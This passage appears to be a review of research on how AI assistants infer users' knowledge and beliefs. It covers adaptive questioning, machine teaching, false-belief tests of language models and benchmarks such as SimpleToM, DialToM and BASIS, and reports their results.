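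The study also used role-players instead of real novices and experts. Most were copies of GPT-4o mini, each given a level and a list of concepts it had to act as if it didn't know. In a second test, ten graduate students in computer science and AI each played all five levels, and PASSING was right 69 and 77 percent of the time with GPT-4o, and 67 and 56 percent with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The students and the simulators worked from descriptions of each level that covered the same five headings as PASSING's form, so they were acting out the signs it looks for. The study therefore shows that a language model can recognise a consistently played role after a question or two, but not whether the same questions would sort real users.

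Two results are still useful for designing an assistant. Overly difficult questions tended to frustrate users, so a question that a user has an even chance of answering, which is ideal in an adaptive test, may be too frustrating in a conversation. Removing the strategies for phrasing questions also lowered user satisfaction with both language models. PASSING's rule for when to stop asking doesn't account for frustration or satisfaction. It stops when the form is full or the limit is reached, even if an earlier reply already settled how it should answer.

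### Choosing what to tell

A teacher who already knows what someone believes can skip the questions and give the information that will change that belief. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) compares how fast a learner can find a cut-off by asking and by being taught. Suppose the cut-off is the lowest passing mark on an exam scored from 0 to 100. A learner who asks about 50, then 25 or 75, and so on, halves the range each time and needs about seven questions. A teacher who knows the passing mark is 63 needs only two examples, a 62 that fails and a 63 that passes.

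Zhu treats teaching as a trade-off. The best set of examples *D* is the one that minimises

$$-\log P(\text{truth} \mid D) + \text{effort}(D),$$

where the first term falls as the learner's belief in the truth rises. In a simple case, a learner thinks two rules equally likely, and each example multiplies the odds of the right one by *e*, or 2.7. If an example costs 0.1, the teacher should give two, which raise the learner's belief in the right rule to 88 percent. If an example costs 0.6, the teacher should give none, because even the first costs more than it gains. Silence thus comes out of the same formula as the choice of what to say.

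The formula requires the teacher to know what the learner considers possible. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, in *A Rational Account of Pedagogical Reasoning* (2014), modelled a teacher who chooses examples in proportion to how strongly they would make the learner believe the right hypothesis:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

A higher *α* makes the teacher more likely to pick the best example. The bookcase builder might consider three rules equally likely: Pythagoras' theorem, adding the two sides, and adding 1 to the longer side. A frame of 3 by 4 feet with a 5-foot brace rules out adding the sides, but 4 + 1 is also 5, so the builder's belief in the theorem rises only to one half. A frame of 6 by 8 feet with a 10-foot brace leaves only the theorem. With *α* at 1, the teacher picks the second frame two times out of three.

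A teacher who had never thought of the "add 1" rule would consider the two frames equally good. *When teaching break downs* describes this kind of failure in adults who taught a simple task. They were highly confident that they had taught it well, and their examples were good for the hypotheses they had in mind, but they overlooked other hypotheses that naive learners found plausible. Teachers can partly remedy this by choosing examples with few possible interpretations. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), people designed necklaces to teach bead patterns. Their necklaces were simpler than chance would produce, and simplicity helped learners.

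Learners can also help correct a teacher's estimate of what they know. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (Chen, Palacci and colleagues, 2024) models a teacher who is unsure what the learner already knows and updates that estimate from the learner's feedback. In two online experiments with 312 adults in total, teachers chose examples to suit the learner's background and adjusted them after feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't fit what they knew. If learners do this reliably, their silence is some evidence that the examples fit, though silence was weak evidence in the tutoring sessions that Person and colleagues studied.

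Giving feedback can take a learner less effort than answering a question. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people taught a robot to sort objects into bins. Each time the teacher picked up an object, the robot looked at the bin where it expected the object to go. In simulations, teachers without this feedback greatly overestimated what the learner could do, while teachers with it mostly tracked the learner accurately. Better tracking led to better examples only when the learner had started with unhelpful beliefs. When the learner lacked a concept it needed, feedback mainly helped the teacher realise that more examples would not help. An assistant could get similar feedback by inviting a user to predict the next step of a procedure.

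Programs can also diagnose while they teach. With simulated students, the one in *Toward In-Context Teaching* taught better than language models did.

### When the teacher misreads the learner

*Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when such an inference is wrong. The learners are programs that move around a grid with four coloured doors and matching keys. Each learner's goal is to open one particular door as fast as possible. Some can see only the 3 × 3 block of squares in front of them, some a 5 × 5 block, and others the whole grid.

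A teacher program watches a learner and uses inverse planning to infer the learner's goal and field of view. The teacher then picks one demonstration to show the learner in a new maze nine times as large. A longer demonstration reveals more keys and doors but carries a larger penalty, up to 0.6 points for the one that shows everything. The learner can then earn up to 1 point, and it earns less the longer it takes. The table gives the learner's points minus the penalty.

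| Teacher | 3 × 3 view, whole episode watched | 3 × 3 view, ten actions watched | Full view, whole episode watched | Full view, ten actions watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model of how learners act | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Approximate model | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Demonstration with the best average value | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Demonstration of everything | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

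Even the approximate model helped considerably after a whole episode, but after ten actions it did worse than no model at all. Under this model, learners who know where their key is go almost straight to it, and the others wander at random. In one episode, a learner with a 3 × 3 view, whose goal was the purple door, was exploring systematically and came near the yellow key by chance. The teacher using this model concluded that the learner's goal was the yellow door and that it could see the whole grid. The exact model avoided this mistake because a learner with that goal and view would have taken a different path.

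Both teachers averaged the value of each demonstration over all the goals and fields of view they thought possible. Averaging protects against acting on a weak guess only if the probabilities are calibrated, and the approximate model became too confident too early. An assistant that tailors its reply to a user's first message could also become overconfident. Until it has better evidence, an answer that suits most people may be safer.

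### Telling people only what affects their plans

A helper usually knows far more than the other person needs. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, give a household robot a rule for choosing among the facts it could share. It predicts what the person will do now, predicts what she would do if she knew the fact, and compares the two plans:

$$\text{value of sharing} = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{plan with the fact} \,\|\, \text{plan without it}) - C.$$

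*C* is the penalty for sending a message, and silence has a value of 0. The robot scores questions the same way, by how much the answer might change its own plan.

For example, suppose a woman setting the table has a 90 percent chance of looking for plates in the cupboard and a 10 percent chance of looking on the coffee table, where they are. If she would certainly go to the coffee table once she knew, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If she were already 90 percent likely to go there, it would be only about 0.1. With a message cost of 0.5, the robot should speak in the first case and stay silent in the second. Telling her where the cupcakes are would have no value because it wouldn't change her plan.

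The rule measures how much a plan changes, not how much it improves. If two drawers are equally close and both contain forks, mentioning one of them scores 0.7 because it turns a 50–50 choice into a certain one, but it saves no time. Ying and colleagues use this measure as a stand-in because the effect of a message on the final result is hard to estimate.

In a simulated household, a person with GOMA's help finished tasks 56 percent faster than a person working alone. In a cooking game that counted each message as one step, games with GOMA took an average of 58 steps, compared with 65 for an assistant that never communicated and 72 for one that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked about progress.

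Twelve people then tried the household task with different assistants. One assistant shared facts that the person didn't know, whether or not they were relevant. This had worked slightly better than silence with simulated people, because the assistant occasionally mentioned something useful. The advantage disappeared with real people because they stopped paying attention to the assistant. Twelve is a small sample, but the result suggests that an unneeded message also makes people less likely to read the next one, an effect that the calculation for the builder left out.

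### What unneeded help costs

Explaining what someone already knows can also make them learn less. Educational psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*, in which support that helps beginners hinders people who know more. One explanation is that beginners need help to keep track of many new pieces of information at once, while more knowledgeable learners have to use attention to match the support to what they already know. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of a particular task. One of its examples is line-by-line translations of Shakespeare, which helped novices but not experts.

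Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner from the 50th to about the 69th percentile. Learners with a lot of prior knowledge did worse with high support, by 0.428 standard deviations, equivalent to a drop from the 50th to about the 33rd percentile. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

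Individual studies don't all agree. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites one in which worked examples were particularly effective for students with more prior knowledge, who may be better at picking out what is relevant. The meta-analysis also compares ways of teaching rather than single replies, so one unnecessary paragraph from an assistant probably does less harm.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how much it helps to know a learner's level. The table shows the average gain over giving everybody low support, for a group of half novices and half experts. The questions are the two from the information gain example, and only learners who answer wrongly get high support.

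| Who gets high support | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everybody | 0.04 |
| Those who fail the easy question (95 and 80 percent answer correctly) | 0.04 |
| Those who fail the better question (90 and 20 percent answer correctly) | 0.18 |
| All novices and no experts | 0.25 |

Explaining everything to everyone, as language models tend to do, gains almost nothing here because the harm to experts nearly cancels the benefit to novices. Asking a single well-chosen question provides about 70 percent of the gain that perfect knowledge would. The easy question adds practically nothing, so an assistant with no better question might as well not ask.

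## Whether language models can say what someone believes

Every rule for when to ask, tell or stay silent depends on an estimate of what the other person believes. An AI assistant usually gets that estimate from a language model, which must therefore distinguish the person's beliefs from the facts. Psychologists developed a test of this ability for children. Since 2023, researchers have given it to dozens of language models, with scores ranging from chance to perfect.

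### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the *false-belief test* in 1983 to find out when children come to understand that other people can be wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. David comes back and wants to put out the wine. The model has to complete the sentence "David thinks the wine is in the ...".

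The right answer is "garage", although the wine is in the fridge. A model that only tracks where things are will answer "fridge". If David had watched Marta move the wine, "fridge" would be right, and the answer wouldn't show whether the model had considered his beliefs. Researchers still need that second version, because a model that always names the original location would pass the first version. A model can pass both only if its answer depends on what David saw.

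In another classic version, the *unexpected contents* task, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so someone who has only read the label believes the bag contains chocolate. In harder, *second-order* versions, the question is what one character thinks another character believes.

### The early dispute

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks by hand for his study. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. It got the unexpected contents task right 90 percent of the time.

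Later that month, Tomer Ullman published small changes to the test that made GPT-3.5 fail. In one, the bag is transparent, so anyone can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 percent probability that the person would believe the label, according to *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024). The 90 percent and 95 percent figures come from different models, so GPT-4 might not have made the same mistake, but the result shows that a model can answer the original story correctly for the wrong reason. Natalie Shapira and others reached a similar conclusion in a study named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. They attributed much of the models' success to shortcuts, such as relying on the test's resemblance to stories in the training data.

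In 2024, James Strachan and others compared models with people on a wide range of established tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony. Critics replied that GPT-4 had probably seen these tests in training. When another group wrote questions from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

The models may also have failed because they did not infer that a transparent bag lets someone see the popcorn, even if they could infer what people believe from what they see. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* tested this by stating the missing inference in the story. Keller and Eisenmann report that spelling out such implications removed many of the errors.

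Newer models handle most of the alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new items based on Ullman's principles, because his originals might now be in the training data. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, writes "nike shoes" on it and then reads the label. Without its thinking mode, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and corrected itself only when asked why. It scored 7 of 14 points overall, compared with 10 when it could reason first. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini scored 9 each.

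Two of the seven alterations accounted for almost all the points that the reasoning models lost. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The right answer is the suitcase, presumably because the flower would be lying on top of it in plain view. de Haan and colleagues think the models fail here because the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Each alteration has two questions, so the scores are too coarse to rank the models.

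### Forty-one open models

Trott and colleagues studied how much of this ability a model can learn from text alone. They tested 41 open models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5) on 192 passages, made from 12 stories with 16 versions each. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, which location the passage mentioned first and last, and whether the final sentence used "thinks" or "looks for".

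For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two locations as the next word:

$$\text{log odds} = \log\frac{P(\text{garage})}{P(\text{fridge})}$$

Positive log odds count as the answer "garage", and negative log odds as "fridge". A model is *sensitive* to what David knows if its log odds are reliably higher when he missed the move than when he saw it. A sensitive model can still give wrong answers. If its log odds are 1.5 when David missed the move and 0.5 when he saw it, it answers "garage" both times and scores 50 percent.

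Only 14 of the 41 models were sensitive. Average accuracy was 56.4 percent, and the best model, OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5 percent. The 613 people who had read these passages in an earlier study were right 82.7 percent of the time. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 8 points. Seven larger models tested separately, including Llama 3 70B, were all sensitive, but none scored above 73.4 percent.

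The wording of the last sentence also mattered. Both people and models named the original location more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". Writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief is uncertain or wrong, and a model can learn that association without working out what anyone saw.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found signs that OLMo 2 13B associates "thinks" with false beliefs. Before fine-tuning, it was above chance on false beliefs only when the sentence contained "thinks". It also tended to answer "garage" for "Marta thinks the wine is in the", although Marta had moved the wine out of the garage herself. It could report where the object started and ended up, and who had moved it, but not who had put it in its original location.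 The association with "thinks" can't explain its whole score, because the wordings with and without "thinks" each appear equally often with true and false beliefs, so a model that relied on wording alone would score 50 percent. Still, a model that misreports Marta's belief doesn't coherently track who knows what.

### Predicting actions and spotting impossible knowledge

A model asked "What does David think?" can infer from the question that beliefs matter. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this cue. In one of its stories, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who stops beside a badly injured person where Mark can't see them. Mark then calls the dog. The model has to choose whether Mark will next look for his dog or phone for help. Mark can't know about the injured person, so the right answer is that he will look for his dog. The test has 500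 such questions, based on summaries of published short stories. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators corrected about 40 percent of them.

A second test reverses the task. The model reads a longer story and must judge whether a character acts on something he or she couldn't know. Half of the 1,000 stories contain such a mistake. On both tests, guessing scores 50 percent.

| | Next action | Impossible knowledge |
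|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 58% | 58% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 57% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 (V3.2) | 57% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 53% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% |

The other models, which included GPT-5-mini and smaller versions of Llama and Qwen3, scored between 47 and 56 percent on next actions.

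Some of the low scores on the second test reflect models giving most stories the same verdict, whether or not the stories were sound. GPT-4o accepted 92 percent of the sound stories but caught only 10 percent of the flawed ones. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86 percent of the flawed stories but also rejected most of the sound ones.

The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions per test. Even if each answered all 50, the plausible range for human accuracy is about 85 to 96 percent on next actions and 67 to 83 percent on impossible knowledge. People therefore do better than the models on next actions, but Claude Opus 4.5 may be nearly as good as people on impossible knowledge.

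Yang and colleagues then told the models to pay attention to what each character knows. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 points on next actions and 12.6 on impossible knowledge, and the best score on next actions reached 85 percent. These gains suggest that many of the models can work out what Mark knows but often don't unless something in the prompt calls for it. Yang and colleagues conclude that models don't yet understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge, but a reminder could hardly help so much if the models lacked this understanding altogether. Another benchmark, SimpleToM, more directly measures the gap between reporting a belief and acting on it.

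The stories may add to the problem. In fiction, an injured person in the bushes is usually there for someone to find, so a model that predicts the plot may have Mark find them. This can only be part of the explanation, because the two people who took the test were rarely misled.

### Results on newer models

The *curse of knowledge* is people's tendency to let what they know affect their estimate of what someone else knows. The human tutors who overestimated their students may have had this bias. GPT-5 showed no sign of it in an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave almost 100 percent to the container that matched the character's belief, even when it had information the character lacked. GPT-4o gave that container 43 percent in one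 condition and about 77 percent in others. However, GPT-5's estimates would be poorly calibrated for a real person, who might look elsewhere out of habit or by mistake.

Some models can also plan actions that give others particular beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested this ability in models and people. On the tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate was 7 points below people's, a difference that could be due to chance, and Claude Opus 4.1's was lower still.

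In the most recent results, models still make many mistakes about nested beliefs, which are beliefs about other people's beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested four models in September 2026 on 1,800 questions. When told to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol got 59.4 percent right, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 45.6 percent. A more structured procedure, HopTrace, raised all four to between 70 and 73 percent. The main runs didn't use the models' extended thinking modes, so the scores may understate what these models can do.

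### Beliefs in the first person

In all of these tests, the model reads about somebody else, whereas users state their own beliefs. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, told 15 models what someone believed and then asked them to confirm that the person believed it. When the belief was false, the models answered correctly 80.7 percent of the time if it was a third person's, but only 54.4 percent of the time if the speaker had said "I believe".

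The researchers later extended the study to 24 models and 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models acknowledged a belief less often when it was false than when it was true.

| | "I believe that ..." | "Mary believes that ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later models | 34.3% | 1.6% |

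Newer models almost never made this mistake about Mary, but they still made it about the user. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, the models included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1.

James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth, instead of answering "10 percent".

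This looks more like a habit of correcting users who say something false than a failure to work out what they believe. The user has just stated the belief, and the same newer models have little trouble with Mary. The habit is often useful, because most people who repeat a myth would benefit from a correction. But a doctor's assistant asked to record what a patient believes needs to record it as stated. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests that a model should first register the person's state of mind and then, if appropriate, check the fact.

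The models in this study are now old, so it can't establish whether current models behave the same way. Researchers could easily repeat it, because the test needs only a stated belief and a question about it.

### Why the results disagree

Model age explains some of the spread. Pythia and Llama 3 are far weaker than GPT-5, and Trott and colleagues say that leading closed models would plausibly do better on their passages. But age can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o makes no errors in one study and scores at chance in another.

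The study without errors is *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). In its passages, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Models have to name the colour Carol thinks the cup is. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were always right, and three open models with about 7 billion parameters nearly always were. These passages state outright who saw what. Trott and colleagues' passages say only that David was out, so the model has to infer that he missed the move. Yang and colleagues also removed any explicit statement that a character didn't know something. GPT-5.4 scored 90 percent on an older collection of rule-generated stories about where objects are, but only 61 percent on predicting next actions.

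Reasoning helps only on some tests. It raised Claude's score on the altered stories, where the difficulty is avoiding the familiar answer. But in predicting next actions, GPT-5 scored 57 percent with low reasoning effort and 58 percent with high effort. More reasoning can correct a careless answer about someone's beliefs, but it doesn't help much if the reasoning leaves those beliefs out. This would also explain why a single reminder helped more than thousands of words of reasoning.

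Contamination can raise or lower scores. A model that has read many versions of the test will do well on another ordinary version, but may also treat an altered story as the familiar one, as Claude did with the flower. The test's format also affects scores. In Steele and colleagues' second-order test, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B completed only 9 percent of the sentences correctly, while the version trained to follow instructions got 94 percent. When the researchers added a short prompt that walked through the two levels of belief, the base version reached about 100 percent, so it already had an ability that plain sentence completion hadn't brought out.

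### Does the test measure the same thing in a model?

A more basic objection is that the false-belief test was designed for children and may measure something else in a language model. Psychologists have argued for decades over what it measures even in children. Passing it also requires following a story and understanding the question, and Rivière and colleagues note that scores are only weakly related to other measures of social understanding. A model may also pass by using shortcuts learned from reading thousands of versions of the test, which no child has done.

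One reply is to design tests in which the known shortcuts fail. Steele and colleagues varied the order of events so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour, and mentioned two colours so that it couldn't succeed by copying the only one. On second-order questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94 percent when the passage contained one colour and 28 percent when it contained two, so anyone who tested it only on one-colour passages would have credited it with an ability it didn't have.

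A second reply is to look inside the model. Steele and colleagues used two passages, one in which Anna believes the cup is blue and one in which she believes it is red. They copied a small part of the model's internal state from the second passage into the first. The model's answer changed from blue to red, so that part of the state carried the colour. The same part carried the colour for questions about reality. A different part, active where the question appears, determined whether the model answered with Anna's belief or with the fact. Changing it switched between those two answers without bringing in a colour from the other passage. Models from three families worked this way.

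This is good evidence that these models represent belief and fact separately, and that they don't get the right answers just by imitating familiar stories. But the evidence comes from short, artificial sentences, and Steele and colleagues didn't test whether the models use the same mechanism to predict what people do.

For someone building an assistant, whether this ability carries over to new situations matters more than whether it counts as theory of mind. A high score on a familiar story is weak evidence that it carries over, because a small change to the story can make the model fail. Failing the transparent-bag version is also weak evidence against it, since the model may misunderstand transparent bags rather than beliefs. The controlled tests are more informative, and they suggest that current models can usually separate a person's belief from the facts when the text makes clear what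 that person saw.

### What the story supplies

That condition is easy to meet in a test but hard to meet in a conversation. David's belief follows almost automatically from what the text says he saw, as in the stories that UserHarness handled so well. But suppose he asks an assistant what food would go well with the wine. Even if the assistant has a message from Marta about the fridge, his question doesn't show whether she told him too. The assistant has to guess from how often people in his position would have heard, or ask him, and a perfect score on the false-belief test would not help it choose between the two.

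The test also specifies which belief the model should consider. In real use, a user may be wrong about any of hundreds of things that bear on a request, and nobody points out which one to check.

David is wrong only because he missed an event. The builder is wrong because he adds the two sides of the frame to get the diagonal, and even a complete record of what he has seen and heard might not reveal that he uses this rule. An assistant would have to infer it from evidence such as a 7-foot plank or a remark about the cut. None of these tests measures whether a language model can do that.

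## Whether language models use what they know about a user's beliefs

Reporting what a user believes and using it in an answer are separate abilities. A language model can correctly answer a question about what David believes and still advise him as if he knew that Marta had moved the wine. Users rarely ask an assistant to report their beliefs, so it matters more in practice whether those beliefs affect its answers when nobody mentions them.

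### Predicting what someone will do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, compared the two abilities using the same stories. Language models wrote the two-sentence stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged sound. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each story comes with three questions.

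- Mental state: is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgment: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The right answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. All three follow because nobody can see into a closed can. Random guessing would score 50 percent on each question.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
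|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Judgment scores of 10 to 25 percent are far below chance, so these models mostly judged Mary as if she had known about the mould, rather than guessing. The wording may partly explain this, because "reasonable" can also mean "wise, given the facts", and buying mouldy crisps isn't wise. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, so it is better evidence of a gap.

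Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5 to 62.8 percent and left Llama's about the same. It helped only a little because the reasoning often left out what the person knew. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the toolbox contained a snake, which the neighbour had no way of knowing.

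Including the model's own answer to the mental-state question in the prompt raised behaviour scores to 82.8 percent for GPT-4o, 89.5 percent for Llama and 96.9 percent for Claude. Claude's judgment score also rose, from 24.9 to 84.1 percent, but the other two models' judgment scores stayed below 50 percent. A more general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect. The models' main problem in predicting behaviour was therefore that, without a specific reminder, they didn't use beliefs they could report when asked.

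*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap in real conversations from counselling, emotional support and fundraising. In one task, models read part of a conversation and picked a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust from lists of four options. In a separate task, they received only a description of these states and had to pick the conversation's real continuation from four candidates. GPT-5 scored 93 to 95 percent on the first task and 15 to 17 percent on the second, where guessing scores 25 percent. Most of the 14 models did about as badly on the second task, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 to 87 percent.

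This result is harder to interpret than SimpleToM's. GPT-4o wrote the wrong continuations to resemble the real one, and a model that scores well below chance must rate some of them as more plausible than what the person actually said. When the researchers replaced them with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score on the counselling items rose from 15 to 95 percent. A professional counsellor answered all 20 sampled items correctly and a second expert got 80 percent, so experts can do the task, but there is no score for ordinary people. An assistant can also normally see the conversation.

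### A game in which telling costs something

In both of these tests, the model predicts or judges somebody else's behaviour. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) instead makes the model decide whether to speak. The model plays a text game in which characters leave and re-enter a room and move objects between a bag, a box and a basket. At the end of a turn, one character has to name what a certain container holds, and a right answer earns that character's team a point. Before the character answers, the model may tell someone what is in the container, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point.

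When a teammate has to answer, telling him about a move loses half a point but gains a full point if he missed it. Telling him is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that he is wrong is above 50 percent, and the player can work out whether he is wrong from who was in the room.

Ackerman tested 28 models on 26 scenarios, each repeated ten times with different objects and containers, and had ten people play each scenario once. When models had to act without first reasoning in writing, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, and the most recent ones matched people at tracking what others knew. With written reasoning, even older models did well on these tasks, and the best were nearly perfect.

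Without written reasoning, models were particularly bad at staying silent, and tended to tell a teammate what was in the container even when he already believed the truth. Explaining the theorem to a builder who is already using it is the same mistake.

Models also had trouble detecting when they lacked information. In some scenarios, the player had to answer after leaving the room while others stayed behind, so the right move was to ask a teammate. No model did much better than chance at this without written reasoning, though several recent models reached human level with it.

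Another experiment suggests that the successful models were tracking knowledge. Models that acted immediately became less accurate when there were extra changes in what someone knew, but extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect on their accuracy.

The ten people came from Slack channels about AI alignment, and Ackerman suspects that they were more attentive than average. Their scores show that the scenarios are clear, but not how well most people would do. The game is also explicitly about what other characters know, whereas SimpleToM's behaviour question doesn't mention knowledge, which may explain why recent models look better in the game.

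### Requests that rest on a false belief

A programmer gets an error saying that a module is missing and asks an assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of packages. Reinstalling the package does what he asked but doesn't fix the error. If the assistant considers why he is asking, it can check which environment is active.

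*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and examines how often such requests occur, based on 100 sessions sampled from SWE-Chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Annotators with software expertise judged 53 of the users' instructions complete and correct. Another 24 left out something necessary, 14 contained a serious mistake, and 9 had both problems. The agent followed the instruction literally in 22 of the 47 sessions with flawed instructions. In 16, it asked for clarification but kept to the user's mistaken view of the problem. It recognised the gap and adapted in only 9, or 19.1 percent.

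That last figure is based on 47 sessions, so its plausible range is about 10 to 33 percent. Half of the flawed instructions were only incomplete, so the 47 percent is not a rate of false beliefs. It may also be too high for coding requests in general, because the researchers picked sessions with more than eight turns, and a request that goes smoothly often needs fewer.

For a controlled test, Ruan and colleagues had a language model write 390 cases about software, teaching, culture and personal preferences. In each, a user has a false belief and makes a request that would make sense if the belief were true. For example, a Western home cook wants to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water to make stock for a Chinese hot pot, assuming that it works like a stock cube, when it is actually a dipping sauce. InternLM, a weaker model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix with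 the water, while GPT-5 replied that the paste didn't belong in the pot.

The tested model receives what the user has observed and the request, but not the user's belief or the real cause of the problem. Another language model checks its solution against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the percentage of criteria the solution meets. The table gives averages over the four subjects.

| Model | Asked only for help | Told to infer the user's beliefs and use them | The same, with ten turns of history |
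|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Ordinary step-by-step prompting gave GPT-5.6-Sol a score of 25.97, hardly better than simply asking for help, while the instruction to infer beliefs raised it to 37.45, so more reasoning in general can't explain the gain. There were exceptions. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on personal preferences with the instruction than without it (27.5 against 31.9), and Qwen3.5-9B gained nothing on software.

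The history helped much more than the instruction did. It records what the user tried and what happened, which is evidence about the real fault as well as the user's belief. With ten turns of history, GPT-5.6-Sol's score for identifying the belief rose by 14 points and its solution score by 31, so much of the improvement probably came from diagnosing the problem better rather than understanding the user better.

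### How much the prompt gives away

Every user in these 390 cases is wrong about something, so an instruction to infer the user's beliefs and use them is also a hint that the beliefs matter, and perhaps that they are wrong. Ruan and colleagues describe this instruction but don't print its wording, so readers can't judge how strong the hint is. Readers also can't tell from these cases whether the instruction makes a model doubt users who are right, as 53 of the 100 programmers in SWE-Chat were.

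The scoring may add to the effect. The guidelines for writing the criteria require a response to explicitly refute the user's misconception, so a response that discusses the misconception could score higher than one that fixes the environment without comment.

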